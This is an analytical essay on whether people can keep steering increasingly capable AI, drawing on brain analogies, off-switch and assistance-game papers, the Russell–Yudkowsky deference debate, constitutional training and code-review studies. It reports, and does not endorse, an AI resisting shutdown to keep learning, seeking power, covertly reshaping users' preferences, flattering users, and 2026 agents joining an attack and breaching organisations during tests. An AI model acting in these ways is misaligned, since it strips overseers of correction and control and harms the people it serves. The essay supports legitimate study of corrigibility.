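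The same evidence counts against calling the steering part "the dumb thing". It can't plan or reason, but it seems to contain many specific instructions about what to reward and when. An animal that learned only from survival or reproduction would learn too late, so evolution supplied many intermediate rewards, for things like warmth, play and exploration. So the brain shows that a system can steer without being intelligent, provided something has already worked out the rewards in detail.

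### What the brain has that people and AI may lack

Reward signals train the cortex throughout life. A woman who moves abroad learns which local foods she enjoys and which manners win approval, without any change to her hypothalamus. Developers also use human judgement to train language models, for example by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. But no current AI system learns fully continuously, as the Asterisk essay points out, and a model's store of knowledge stops growing once its training ends.

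After that, users steer the model with requests. A request only gives the model information about what somebody wants, whereas hunger changes what the cortex finds rewarding. The model acts on the request because its training inclined it to. The people who steer AI the way the brainstem steers the cortex are therefore mostly the developers who choose training signals. An office worker who dislikes what an AI agent does can change its instructions but not what it learned to pursue.

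The steering subsystem also has its own senses. The learning subsystem receives vision through the visual cortex, while the steering subsystem receives it through the superior colliculus. In mice, an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird of prey, triggers a circuit that makes the animal run. Byrnes argues that the genome could not wire this reaction to the visual cortex, because no one can know in advance which neurons there will learn to represent such a shape. The steering subsystem can therefore react to some dangers regardless of what the cortex has learned.

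People who direct AI often lack an independent source of this kind. At Anthropic, people see very few of the transcripts that automated systems flag, so they learn about most of the agents' behaviour through other software. If a manager relies on AI to summarise what her agents did, she will reward what the summary describes. The patient with prostate cancer has one advantage over her, because he will notice incontinence himself, but only after the operation.

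Another difficulty is that the steering subsystem has to reward behaviour it has no concepts for. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires will feel ashamed, but her hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague or a mistake. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from whatever the cortex is currently representing. A thought about the colleague can then trigger an innate reaction to losing status. The Asterisk essay similarly describes laughter as beginning as a reaction to mild signs of danger in a safe setting, such as tickling, and gradually extending to jokes through learned predictions.

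A similar arrangement might let people steer an AI whose plans they could not follow, if a second model learned to predict how people would react to the results. To replace the people it imitates, that model would also have to predict their reactions correctly for plans quite unlike any they had reacted to before. The steering subsystem can correct a wrong prediction when the real food or insult arrives, but people may not get a clear result to react to for years, or at all.

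The limbic system and the cortex also share a body. A cortex that let the body starve would die too, and natural selection has removed brains that often did this. AI systems depend on people for now, because people build the chips and keep the power on. But they depend only on some people's work, and that dependence would end if robots did the work instead. Dependence also doesn't make an AI system care about the people it depends on. Its training would have to give it that aim. Customers abandon products they dislike, which acts a little like natural selection, but this favours the systems that customers like when they are choosing.

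A less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one without sharing its body. The Asterisk essay reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has become more hopeful because a baby can strongly control its mother, who is more intelligent and powerful than it is. This is a better precedent than the brain in that the two have separate bodies and the baby can't train her from scratch. But the baby's cries work because evolution gave mothers brains that respond to them, and a baby can't create that response in a mother who lacks it. The baby also has a very limited role, since it gets food and comfort but doesn't choose where the family lives.

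Lastly, evolution shaped the limbic system and the cortex over hundreds of millions of years, and an animal with badly chosen rewards could die without its species dying out. By contrast, developers release new AI models every few months, and a failure in a very powerful system might harm everyone at once. People are also closer to each other in ability than they would be to a superintelligent AI, so when one person's desires become dangerous, others can usually stop that person.

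Unlike the brainstem, which did not design the cortex, people design AI systems and can test them, study their workings and decide not to build them. How much this advantage helps depends on whether people know what to aim for. Byrnes says nobody knows how to build a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants. According to a summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he regards the design of reward functions as a central unsolved problem.

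Byrnes's comparison may also apply better to future AI than to today's. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, he guessed that the methods used for language models would plateau and that more brain-like systems would eventually follow. He conceded that the methods had not plateaued yet, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic gives no sign that they have. If language models keep improving until they outperform people at everything, we will learn less from the brain about how to steer them than he hopes.

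### How steering fails inside the brain

Even with all these advantages, the brain's steering goes wrong in familiar ways, and contraception is the best-known example. The desire for sex evolved because it led to children, but people used their intelligence to satisfy the desire without having children. Musk describes this as a success in which the cortex serves the limbic system very well, but it is a failure when measured by what the desire evolved to achieve.

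Which verdict matters for AI depends on whether people would be in the position of the limbic system or of evolution. Contraception is an encouraging example if people only need their immediate desires satisfied. But people, unlike the hypothalamus, know that what they desire and approve of can differ from what they care about. If an AI system were rewarded for patients' ratings after each consultation, it could raise them by making surgery sound less risky. The man who minds incontinence would rate it highly until after the operation. This failure is plausible because language models already tend to agree with users' mistaken beliefs.

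Drugs such as cocaine interfere with the signal itself by raising dopamine directly. In a simple model, suppose a snack gives a reward of 10, nothing else follows, and the learner corrects half of its prediction error each time. Its estimate of the snack's value goes from 0 to 5, then 7.5, and levels off at 10, where the error is zero. If each dose of a drug instead produces an error of at least 3, however much the learner expected, its estimate of the drug's value rises by at least 1.5 every time and never levels off. Real addiction is more complicated, but the model shows why a learner could come to value a drug above things that give much larger real rewards. The Asterisk essay suggests that addiction is a failure of the brain's internal teaching. An AI system that found a way to alter its own ratings would be in a similar position.

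People can also override a drive by reasoning. Hunger strikers refuse food for weeks, and people who know they will not feel like exercising pay for a course in advance so that they will go. Byrnes holds that explicit goals like these come from innate drives combined with what a person has learned. A hunger striker's drives for fairness or for the respect of her comrades, for example, may outweigh her hunger. If so, the innate drives together still control the cortex, but no single drive is sure to prevail. An instruction to stop could be outweighed in the same way if an AI's training had taught it to treat the instruction as only one consideration among others.

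Easy substitutes can satisfy other drives. Artificial sweeteners satisfy a taste for sugar without supplying the energy that made the taste useful. AI companions may do something similar for loneliness. Futurism describes adults and children forming deep romantic attachments to chatbots. We can't tell from such stories whether the attachments replace human company or fill a gap that nothing else would have filled.

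### Could AI reshape the wants that steer it?

The cortex can avoid, satisfy or drug the steering subsystem, but can't easily rewrite it, because most of the subsystem's rules are innate. Human goals and values are much easier to change, because people learn them from parents, friends, books and now conversations with AI. If the system that people are supposed to steer can change what they want, their wants are no longer an independent control on it.

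Musk seems to expect something like this. In an undated post reported by Futurism, he wrote that "AI is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", using gaming slang for beating an opponent with one hit. He also predicted that AI would increase the birth rate, adding "we're gonna program it that way". Futurism doubts that chatbots could do this, because having children depends on costs and many other things a chatbot cannot change. Whether or not it would work, the plan puts a company in charge of what its customers want, so neither the AI nor most of its users would be in control.

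The evidence that AI can persuade people is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people sometimes tell researchers they have changed their minds but don't act any differently.

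This does not show that AI can replace people's values. Someone who gives to a charity after a conversation may already have cared about its cause and learned only that the charity was effective. Such persuasion can help people to steer, since the patient needs to know how likely incontinence is before he can say how much he minds it. In experiments like these, people also decide what the AI should argue for, so the nearer danger is that some people will use AI to change what others want. An AI might also do this for its own ends, but it would need both the skill and a reason to use it.

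An experiment could come closer to testing the threat to the steering role. Researchers could ask patients how they weigh length of life against side effects, then have them discuss their options with one of two AI systems. Both systems would give the same facts, but one would covertly favour surgery and the other monitoring. If the patients' stated priorities shifted to match the option their system favoured and stayed that way for months, their answers would no longer be an independent source of aims. A hospital that asked about priorities only after these conversations would find that patients agreed with the system, but would not detect that the system had changed their priorities.

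### Intelligence without drives of its own

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that an AI would have no reason to take control from people, because intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. Evolution gave our ancestors drives for survival and status because they lived in competitive social groups. An AI system has no such history, so it would want power only if someone built that desire in. On this view, an AI resembles a cortex without a hypothalamus, and people can supply the missing drives.

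Byrnes's work supports the first half of this. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If intelligence does not bring guilt and sympathy, it presumably does not bring ambition either. But the example also means that greater intelligence alone won't make an AI system kind. Byrnes expects developers to give AI systems drives unlike any animal's, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance, unless someone works out how human social instincts operate and persuades developers to copy them.

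A system could also seek power without an innate drive for it, because power is useful for almost any goal. Byrnes makes the same point about curiosity. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information even without an innate curiosity drive, once it had learned that information helps. It might likewise resist being switched off, because then it could not finish the solar cell. Zador and LeCun are probably right that intelligence alone creates no wish to dominate, but a system that people use has to have some goal, and that goal may be enough to make it seek power.

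According to the Asterisk essay, LeCun's proposed design for advanced AI overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain. LeCun and Byrnes differ mainly over how hard it will be to choose the system's goals. Byrnes has done the most to repair the brain analogy, but he does not find it very reassuring. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that aligning AI is much harder than most researchers who work on language models believe, though not as hard as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky believes.

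### Has evolution already solved the problem once?

The same biology can be read more optimistically, as a precedent for successful alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has served evolution's measure of success, the spread of genes. If intelligence usually turned species away from reproduction, the essay says, we should find the ruins of earlier species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing and die out, but we don't. Humans, meanwhile, have multiplied into the billions despite contraception.

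The missing ruins are weak evidence, however. As far as we know, only one species on Earth has ever developed advanced technology, so there may have been no other civilisations to fail. The essay concedes that we would not be here to discuss this if our ancestors had failed. Reliable contraception is also only a few generations old, and birth rates have fallen in many of the countries that use it most. If people one day copied their minds into computers and gave up biological children, their genes would have lost completely, even if the arrangement had worked well until then.

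Others find the precedent inside the brain. They suggest that reasoning began as a tool for particular tasks, and that older parts of the brain gave it more freedom as it proved useful. People might extend trust to AI in the same gradual way. This account relies on the layered history that Byrnes rejects. A more awkward problem is that people also use reasoning to override their urges for their own good, as when someone pays for an exercise course in advance so that she won't be too lazy to go. A well-meaning AI that treated people this way might hide an approaching asteroid until they had no choice but to give it more power. People could not use honesty to distinguish it from a malicious AI, because both would be deceiving them.

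It is also hard to say whether the arrangement in the brain is good for the limbic system, the part that steers. Musk's evidence was that nobody wants to lose either part, but the people who told him so were using the cortex to say it, which Fridman, the podcast's host, called "the part that tells the story". A hypothalamus cannot report whether it would prefer a different arrangement, and the question may not even make sense. The question does make sense for people, because they can object to how an AI system treats them. *Alignment as Neural Integration*, which builds a research proposal on the analogy, supports its claim that human thought is "limbic-first" partly with the finding that primates in larger groups have larger neocortices. That finding may explain why the cortex grew, but it doesn't show how well the cortex serves the rest of the brain.

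Musk has become less hopeful that people will control AI. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Asked whether people would still be in control in ten, he said it was "unlikely" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*). He argued that the gap in intelligence would be so large that it is as hard to imagine people in charge of AI as chimpanzees in charge of people (transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

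Chimpanzees and the hypothalamus are both far less intelligent than a human cortex, but only the hypothalamus influences what the cortex pursues, because its signals train the cortex. A gap in intelligence therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the less intelligent side has influence. Musk's forecast follows only if human judgement no longer shapes the goals of AI systems by the time they are far more intelligent than people, or if the systems can circumvent that judgement.

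His forecast is also compatible with his earlier idea that people will give AI meaning. The hypothalamus does not understand the cortex's plans and cannot replace a cortex that serves it badly. An AI could likewise keep trying to satisfy human wants after people had lost the power to change its course. The patient would then depend on the system to understand his wishes, because he could not change a treatment that didn't suit him.

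## Would an AI that had learned our values still need to ask us?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues think AI systems should start out unsure of what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a system has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because people have information about their wants that it lacks. That reason weakens as the system learns more about what they want.

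### Serving a goal the AI does not know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. If the human makes coffee every morning, the robot learns that she wants coffee, but it doesn't start wanting coffee itself. Its goal is always to serve her, and it uses her behaviour as evidence about how to do that. A reward signal in the brain, by contrast, changes what the cortex pursues.

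The human in this game has a reason to teach as well as to act. In one of the paper's examples, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less to her, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

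Assistance games have been much easier to analyse than to build. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, also from 2025, as the first method that scales. It helped players in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Those goals were all things to build in the game, which are very different from the aims of a patient choosing a treatment.

### Why an AI would let someone stop it

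*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to analyze when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an AI system could book surgery for the man with prostate cancer. Doing nothing has a value of 0. The AI thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that surgery suits his priorities, in which case it is worth +10, and a probability of 0.2 that he would bitterly regret it, in which case it is worth −20. The average values are:

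- Booking without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Asking, if he always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Asking is better because he would refuse the surgery in exactly the cases where it would be bad for him. But he may also make mistakes. If he gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. The next table shows what happens as the AI becomes more confident that surgery suits him.

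| Probability that surgery suits him | Value of booking | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking pays if he errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

When the AI is 99 per cent confident, even a perfect judge improves the result by only 0.2, and a person who misjudges their own priorities one time in twenty makes it worse on average. If information is the only reason to consult people, an AI will consult them less as it learns.

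How soon an AI can stop asking depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −20, an AI that was 99 per cent confident would do better to do nothing than to book the surgery. Asking would beat doing nothing as long as the person it asked was right slightly more than half the time. So an AI that had stopped asking about routine matters could still have good reason to ask before doing something that might be disastrous.

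Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the person always chooses correctly, a robot that is uncertain whether its action is good or bad always does better by waiting for her. If she sometimes errs, and the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she approves an action of value U, and E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term with σ² is the benefit of hearing from someone who tends to approve good actions, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. The other term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, and it remains as long as she makes mistakes. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that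 a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Designers can't avoid this by keeping the robot permanently unsure, because a robot that ignores what it has learned serves people badly. In the paper's simulations, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Reasons to stop asking sooner

Asking is less useful if the person may make mistakes, and also if the AI may misunderstand the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The assistant thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5. That advantage disappears if the assistant mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2 per cent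 of the time. Neth adds that an AI designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes might avoid even free information, because it could be misleading.

People may also give bad answers because they don't know what the AI knows. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI has some code for deleting a user's files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. Each combination is equally likely:

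| Her system | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1, where a mistake would crash the computer, and approve on version 2, which gives an average result of 1. If the AI runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average is 1.75. Asking her every time gives a worse result even though she wants the right thing and reasons perfectly.

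The AI could solve this problem by telling her which code it has. That gets harder when the AI's information is too complicated to explain. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI's information already includes everything relevant that the human knows, the pair can do as well as possible without the AI asking. This requires more than knowing the human's values. An AI could know exactly how the patient feels about incontinence and still need to ask whether anyone else can look after his wife.

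### Listening without obeying

An AI can keep learning from people's orders after it has stopped always following them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at every step and can choose whether to follow it. A robot that always obeys does only as well as the person giving the orders, but one that infers her preferences from all her orders can do better by ignoring those she gives by mistake.

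Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, its best policy never does worse on average than obedience. The two are the same only if the person never makes mistakes. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was for what was already the best available action. At that point, new orders no longer affected what the robot did, even though it had learned what to do from the person's earlier orders.

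Disobeying would be fine if the robot had learned the right values. Milli and colleagues found that when a robot's model of a person's values left out something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant considerations instead, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

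### Fully updated deference

The LessWrong forum entry *updated deference* uses the weakening of the incentive as an objection to the whole approach. An AI that is unsure of people's values might let them switch it off because they know better. But it could instead avoid being switched off, learn their values by watching them, and then act on what it has learned.

In the surgery example, asking a man who errs one time in ten is worth 6.8. If the AI could work out his priorities with certainty from his records and conversations, it could get 8 without asking. An AI that expects to learn his priorities later has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

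Making an AI believe that it can never learn people's values by watching them would not keep it deferring to them. The AI defers to people only because it believes their behaviour reflects their values, and if so, it can learn those values from their behaviour. If nothing it could observe would reduce its uncertainty, it would act on the average of the values people might have, much as if it had a fixed goal.

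*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Astral Codex Ten, includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI that had learned our values would still need to ask us. The post describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It needs people to tell it the colour, but has no reason to listen to them after that.

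Russell replied that this AI starts out certain of something absurd. A sensibly designed AI would give some probability to every set of values people might have, so it would stay cautious and ask permission. He added that it should also ask before refusing to be switched off in order to keep observing, because refusing is an action that might harm people. And if the AI ended up with values 0.1 per cent different from people's own, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

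Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on values far from human ones. According to the post, the central disagreement is whether the AI's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct.

Russell's 99.9 per cent is reassuring only if a small error in the learned values means a small loss for people. An AI that slightly misjudged how much the patient minds incontinence would usually choose well for him, but one whose model left incontinence out might choose surgery every time, with great confidence. Even if Russell is right about safety, people would have less and less to do, because the AI would stop asking once it no longer needed their answers.

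### Do people have complete values to learn?

The calculations assume that the patient's priorities exist before anyone asks him. Ruth Chang disputes this in *Human in the Loop!* for what she calls hard choices, in which neither option is better but they aren't equally good. If surgery and regular tests were equally good for him, a slightly shorter hospital stay would make surgery the better option, but in a hard choice, a small improvement like that doesn't.

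Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that people can settle hard choices by committing to one option. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that committing to becoming a philosopher gave her more reason to be one than to be a lawyer. She thinks machines cannot do this for people, and she wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and pass them to people. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), a person could then either "commit", which would also influence the AI's later decisions, or "drift", which would settle only the current case.

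If Chang is right, the AI can't learn the answer in advance, because there isn't one until the patient commits. It might still predict his commitment very accurately. Chang could reply that a prediction is not a commitment, just as predicting that someone will make a promise doesn't bind him to it. That seems right, but if neither treatment is better for him, an AI that picks one doesn't give him a worse treatment, though it does take away his chance to make the choice his own.

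Her argument also covers only some choices. Most of an AI agent's daily decisions, such as which software library to use, involve no commitment of this kind. People often drift rather than commit even in important matters, and those who would have drifted lose less when an AI chooses for them.

The AI would also have to recognise which choices are hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents which optimise several objectives cannot do this because of how they work. Such an agent might assign weights to length of life and continence, add up the scores and report that surgery scores slightly higher. It would have no reason to ask the patient, even though the result depended on weights he had never chosen. Wang also thinks that adding a human to the process is not enough in many settings.

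### Values that change

A person's values may change after an AI has learned them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the patient's priorities reverse. An AI that was 99 per cent sure of them last year, and has learned nothing since, should now be only 94 per cent sure. Asking him would then be worthwhile if he errs less than about 11 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent last year. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that current methods of training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

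People's values change, but this does not guarantee them a lasting role. It gives an AI a reason to update its information, which the AI could do by watching them. A system that talked to a patient every week might notice his priorities shifting before he did.

The AI may itself change people's preferences, which is a harder problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that existing training methods may reward AI systems for influencing those preferences in questionable ways.

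That paper also allows that the same event can be good by a person's present values and bad by his later ones. Suppose conversations with an AI gradually persuade the patient to care less about incontinence. Surgery is then wrong by his old priorities and right by his new ones. The AI could learn both sets of priorities by observing him more, but not which set should count. Somebody has to decide, and if nobody asks the patient, the AI's designers will have decided for him, perhaps without noticing.

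### Mistakes the AI cannot detect

People have a stronger reason to stay involved if the AI's model of their values could be wrong without showing it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studied methods that infer goals from behaviour by assuming how goals lead to behaviour. For many such assumptions, even a tiny error can make the inferred goals unreliable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly to basing alignment on preferences. A man may prefer not to think about his illness and still value making an informed choice, so an AI that learned only the preference would wrongly leave him alone.

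People have reason to check the AI for errors of this kind, but such an error doesn't prompt the AI to ask. If its model leaves out the patient's wife, his refusal of surgery looks like a mistake, and the AI may become more confident that it should overrule him. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's error in the set of possible goals can remove the AI's incentive to accept shutdown, so the incentive can fail in one of the cases where people most need it.

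Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order and records whether it would have done so if it had relied on its own model. If it would often have refused, its model probably lacks something that matters to the person, and the robot should keep obeying. This test could reveal a missing consideration that often affects orders, but it would probably miss one that matters only in rare emergencies.

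Carey prefers systems that would obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part of them worked, even if the rest of their model of human values was wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as part of what people tell the AI about their preferences. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another. If obeying the command ranked that high, it would outweigh the AI's view of the patient's priorities, however confident the AI was. People would then keep the power to stop the AI because its designers had given obedience that rank, whether or not the AI expected to learn anything from being stopped.

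### Being asked when the answer is predictable

Suppose an AI could predict with 99.9% accuracy whether a patient would consent to surgery, and this patient would have consented. Most people would still object if the hospital operated without asking him, because he has a right to decide.

Part of this objection fits within an assistance game, because people value being asked. When the AI is 99 per cent confident, consulting a man who errs one time in twenty is worth about 0.3 less than booking the surgery without asking. If making the decision himself is worth more than 0.3 to him, the AI should ask, and an AI that stopped asking would have an incomplete model of his values.

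But a preference for being asked is supposed to be easier to override than a right to be asked. The same patient wouldn't want the hospital to consult him about which database stores his results. If an AI asked about everything, he would soon approve its requests without reading them, so somebody has to choose which decisions are worth his attention. If the AI chooses, it controls when he gets to decide.

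### From rating answers to writing principles

Developers of language models have already stopped asking people many of the questions they used to ask. In the usual method, human raters compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. Developers then trained a second model to predict the ratings and used its scores as a reward when training the language model.

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced some human raters with a short list of written principles. A language model criticised its own answers to harmful requests and rewrote them to follow the principles. It then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, but Anthropic still used human ratings of helpfulness.

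Companies have since relied more on written principles to train their models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, which teaches models the text of its safety rules and uses another model to grade their answers against those rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its guidance. Claude uses the document to produce training examples and rank possible answers. In programming and mathematics, automatic tests supply much of the reward. Companies do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much they still use human ratings.

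The people who write the principles steer the AI at a more general level than the raters did. A rater's choice is one example among many thousands, but changing one sentence of a constitution can affect every answer it applies to. Writing principles also takes far fewer people than rating answers, and influence has shifted from the raters to a few writers.

The AI now makes some of the judgements, rather than the people who wrote its principles. Suppose a medical system has one principle about protecting patients' health and another about respecting their priorities. When a man refuses an operation that would probably lengthen his life but could leave him incontinent, the model has to decide which principle matters more. A rater who had lived with incontinence might have given a lower rating to an answer that pressed him to have the operation. The people who wrote the principles could add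 a rule for such cases, but only if they thought of it.

Developers could measure how much the AI still needs human judgment by having people rate a random sample of its comparisons without seeing its choices. In some disagreements, the AI would have misapplied a principle, while in others it would have applied the principle correctly but people would dislike the result and want to change the principle. If misapplications became rare and people still kept revising the principles, that would be evidence that their role had shifted from judging individual comparisons to deciding what the principles should be. If people nearly always accepted the results, those who write the principles would also have little left to do.

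An AI could eventually draft the principles as well, based on what it had learned about people, and leave the human authors to approve them. Russell defends this kind of step in his exchange with Yudkowsky, comparing it to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of an enormous number, which is progress if the method is correct. But *updated deference* points out that an AI might resist changes to how it learns values for the same reason it would resist changes to the values themselves. The human authors would therefore keep a steering role only if they could still change the principles after the AI had learned them. The patient already lacks that power. He can tell the system about his own case, but whether it asks him first depends on what its developers have taught it.

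## Can people direct systems whose work they cannot check?

The power to change an AI system's principles is of little use to people who can't tell when those principles are causing harm, so someone has to watch what the system does. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that this will become a large part of human work, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do.

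In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a keynote talk, Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but stays in control. He also compares AI to a ship's engine. The people who row a boat also steer it, but a modern ship may have dozens of specialised jobs concerned with where it goes and how it gets there.

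Part of his argument is that writing code, the work AI does best, was only about a third of software engineering by his estimate. The other parts are deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes understanding the program well enough to answer for it. AI is shrinking the coding third, while the rest is arguably growing. He expects AI to keep improving at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and people to keep the others, such as judging whether a system is any good. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely, and that people are unlikely to hand over the rest because of "unknown unknowns".

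Unreliable agents also need more supervision. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy had risen dramatically, but their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time may always succeed at the same 70 tasks in 100, or it may have a 30 per cent chance of failing at each task. A manager can give the first kind of agent those 70 tasks and do the other 30 herself, but with the second kind she has to check all 100.

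AI agents' behaviour in 2026 supports the claim that somebody still needs to watch them. In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

Narayanan's forecast is partly a recommendation. He thinks it would be dystopian for AI systems to own companies and hire and fire people, even if the systems were aligned, and he wants policies to prevent it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes his and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling it is enough without aligning it.

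The hardest part of supervising AI is checking its work, a difficulty that the comparison with a crane leaves out. A crane operator can see when the load has landed in the wrong place, but someone supervising an AI system that writes ten thousand lines of code often can't tell whether it has done what she wanted.

### How supervision wears down

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave the operators the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operators must also take over when the automation fails, although they have had little recent practice. The rest of the time, they watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and even a highly motivated person can't do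 that attentively for more than about half an hour.

Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer makes a decision because it can do so better or faster than the operator, the operator can't check in real time whether the decision is right, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This applies directly to advanced AI. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

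AI agents give people too much to review, a problem Bainbridge's operators did not have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes accepted into the company's software. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and about 90 per cent of them carried the company's label for AI-written code.

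The total number of changes more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose only by half. The table scales the results to 100 changes in early 2025. Its figures are approximate because they combine volumes and percentages that may have slightly different starting dates.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
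| Changes on which a person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Changes that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, even though the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. AI reviewers examined 84 per cent of changes, up from about 19 per cent.

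This counts against the idea that people will move from doing the work to checking it. When AI took over most of the coding at this company, it also took over much of the checking. If writing code really was a third of the job, even instant coding could have raised output by only 50%. The company's output doubled, perhaps partly because people reviewed less, although a count of changes is a crude measure. Narayanan could reply that supervision includes deciding what to build and designing tests, neither of which the study measured.

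He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So human review may have been preventing few serious mistakes. But these measures can miss security flaws, and code that works now may be hard to maintain later. Programmers also learn how their company's software works partly by reviewing code, so those who review less may be worse supervisors in a few years.

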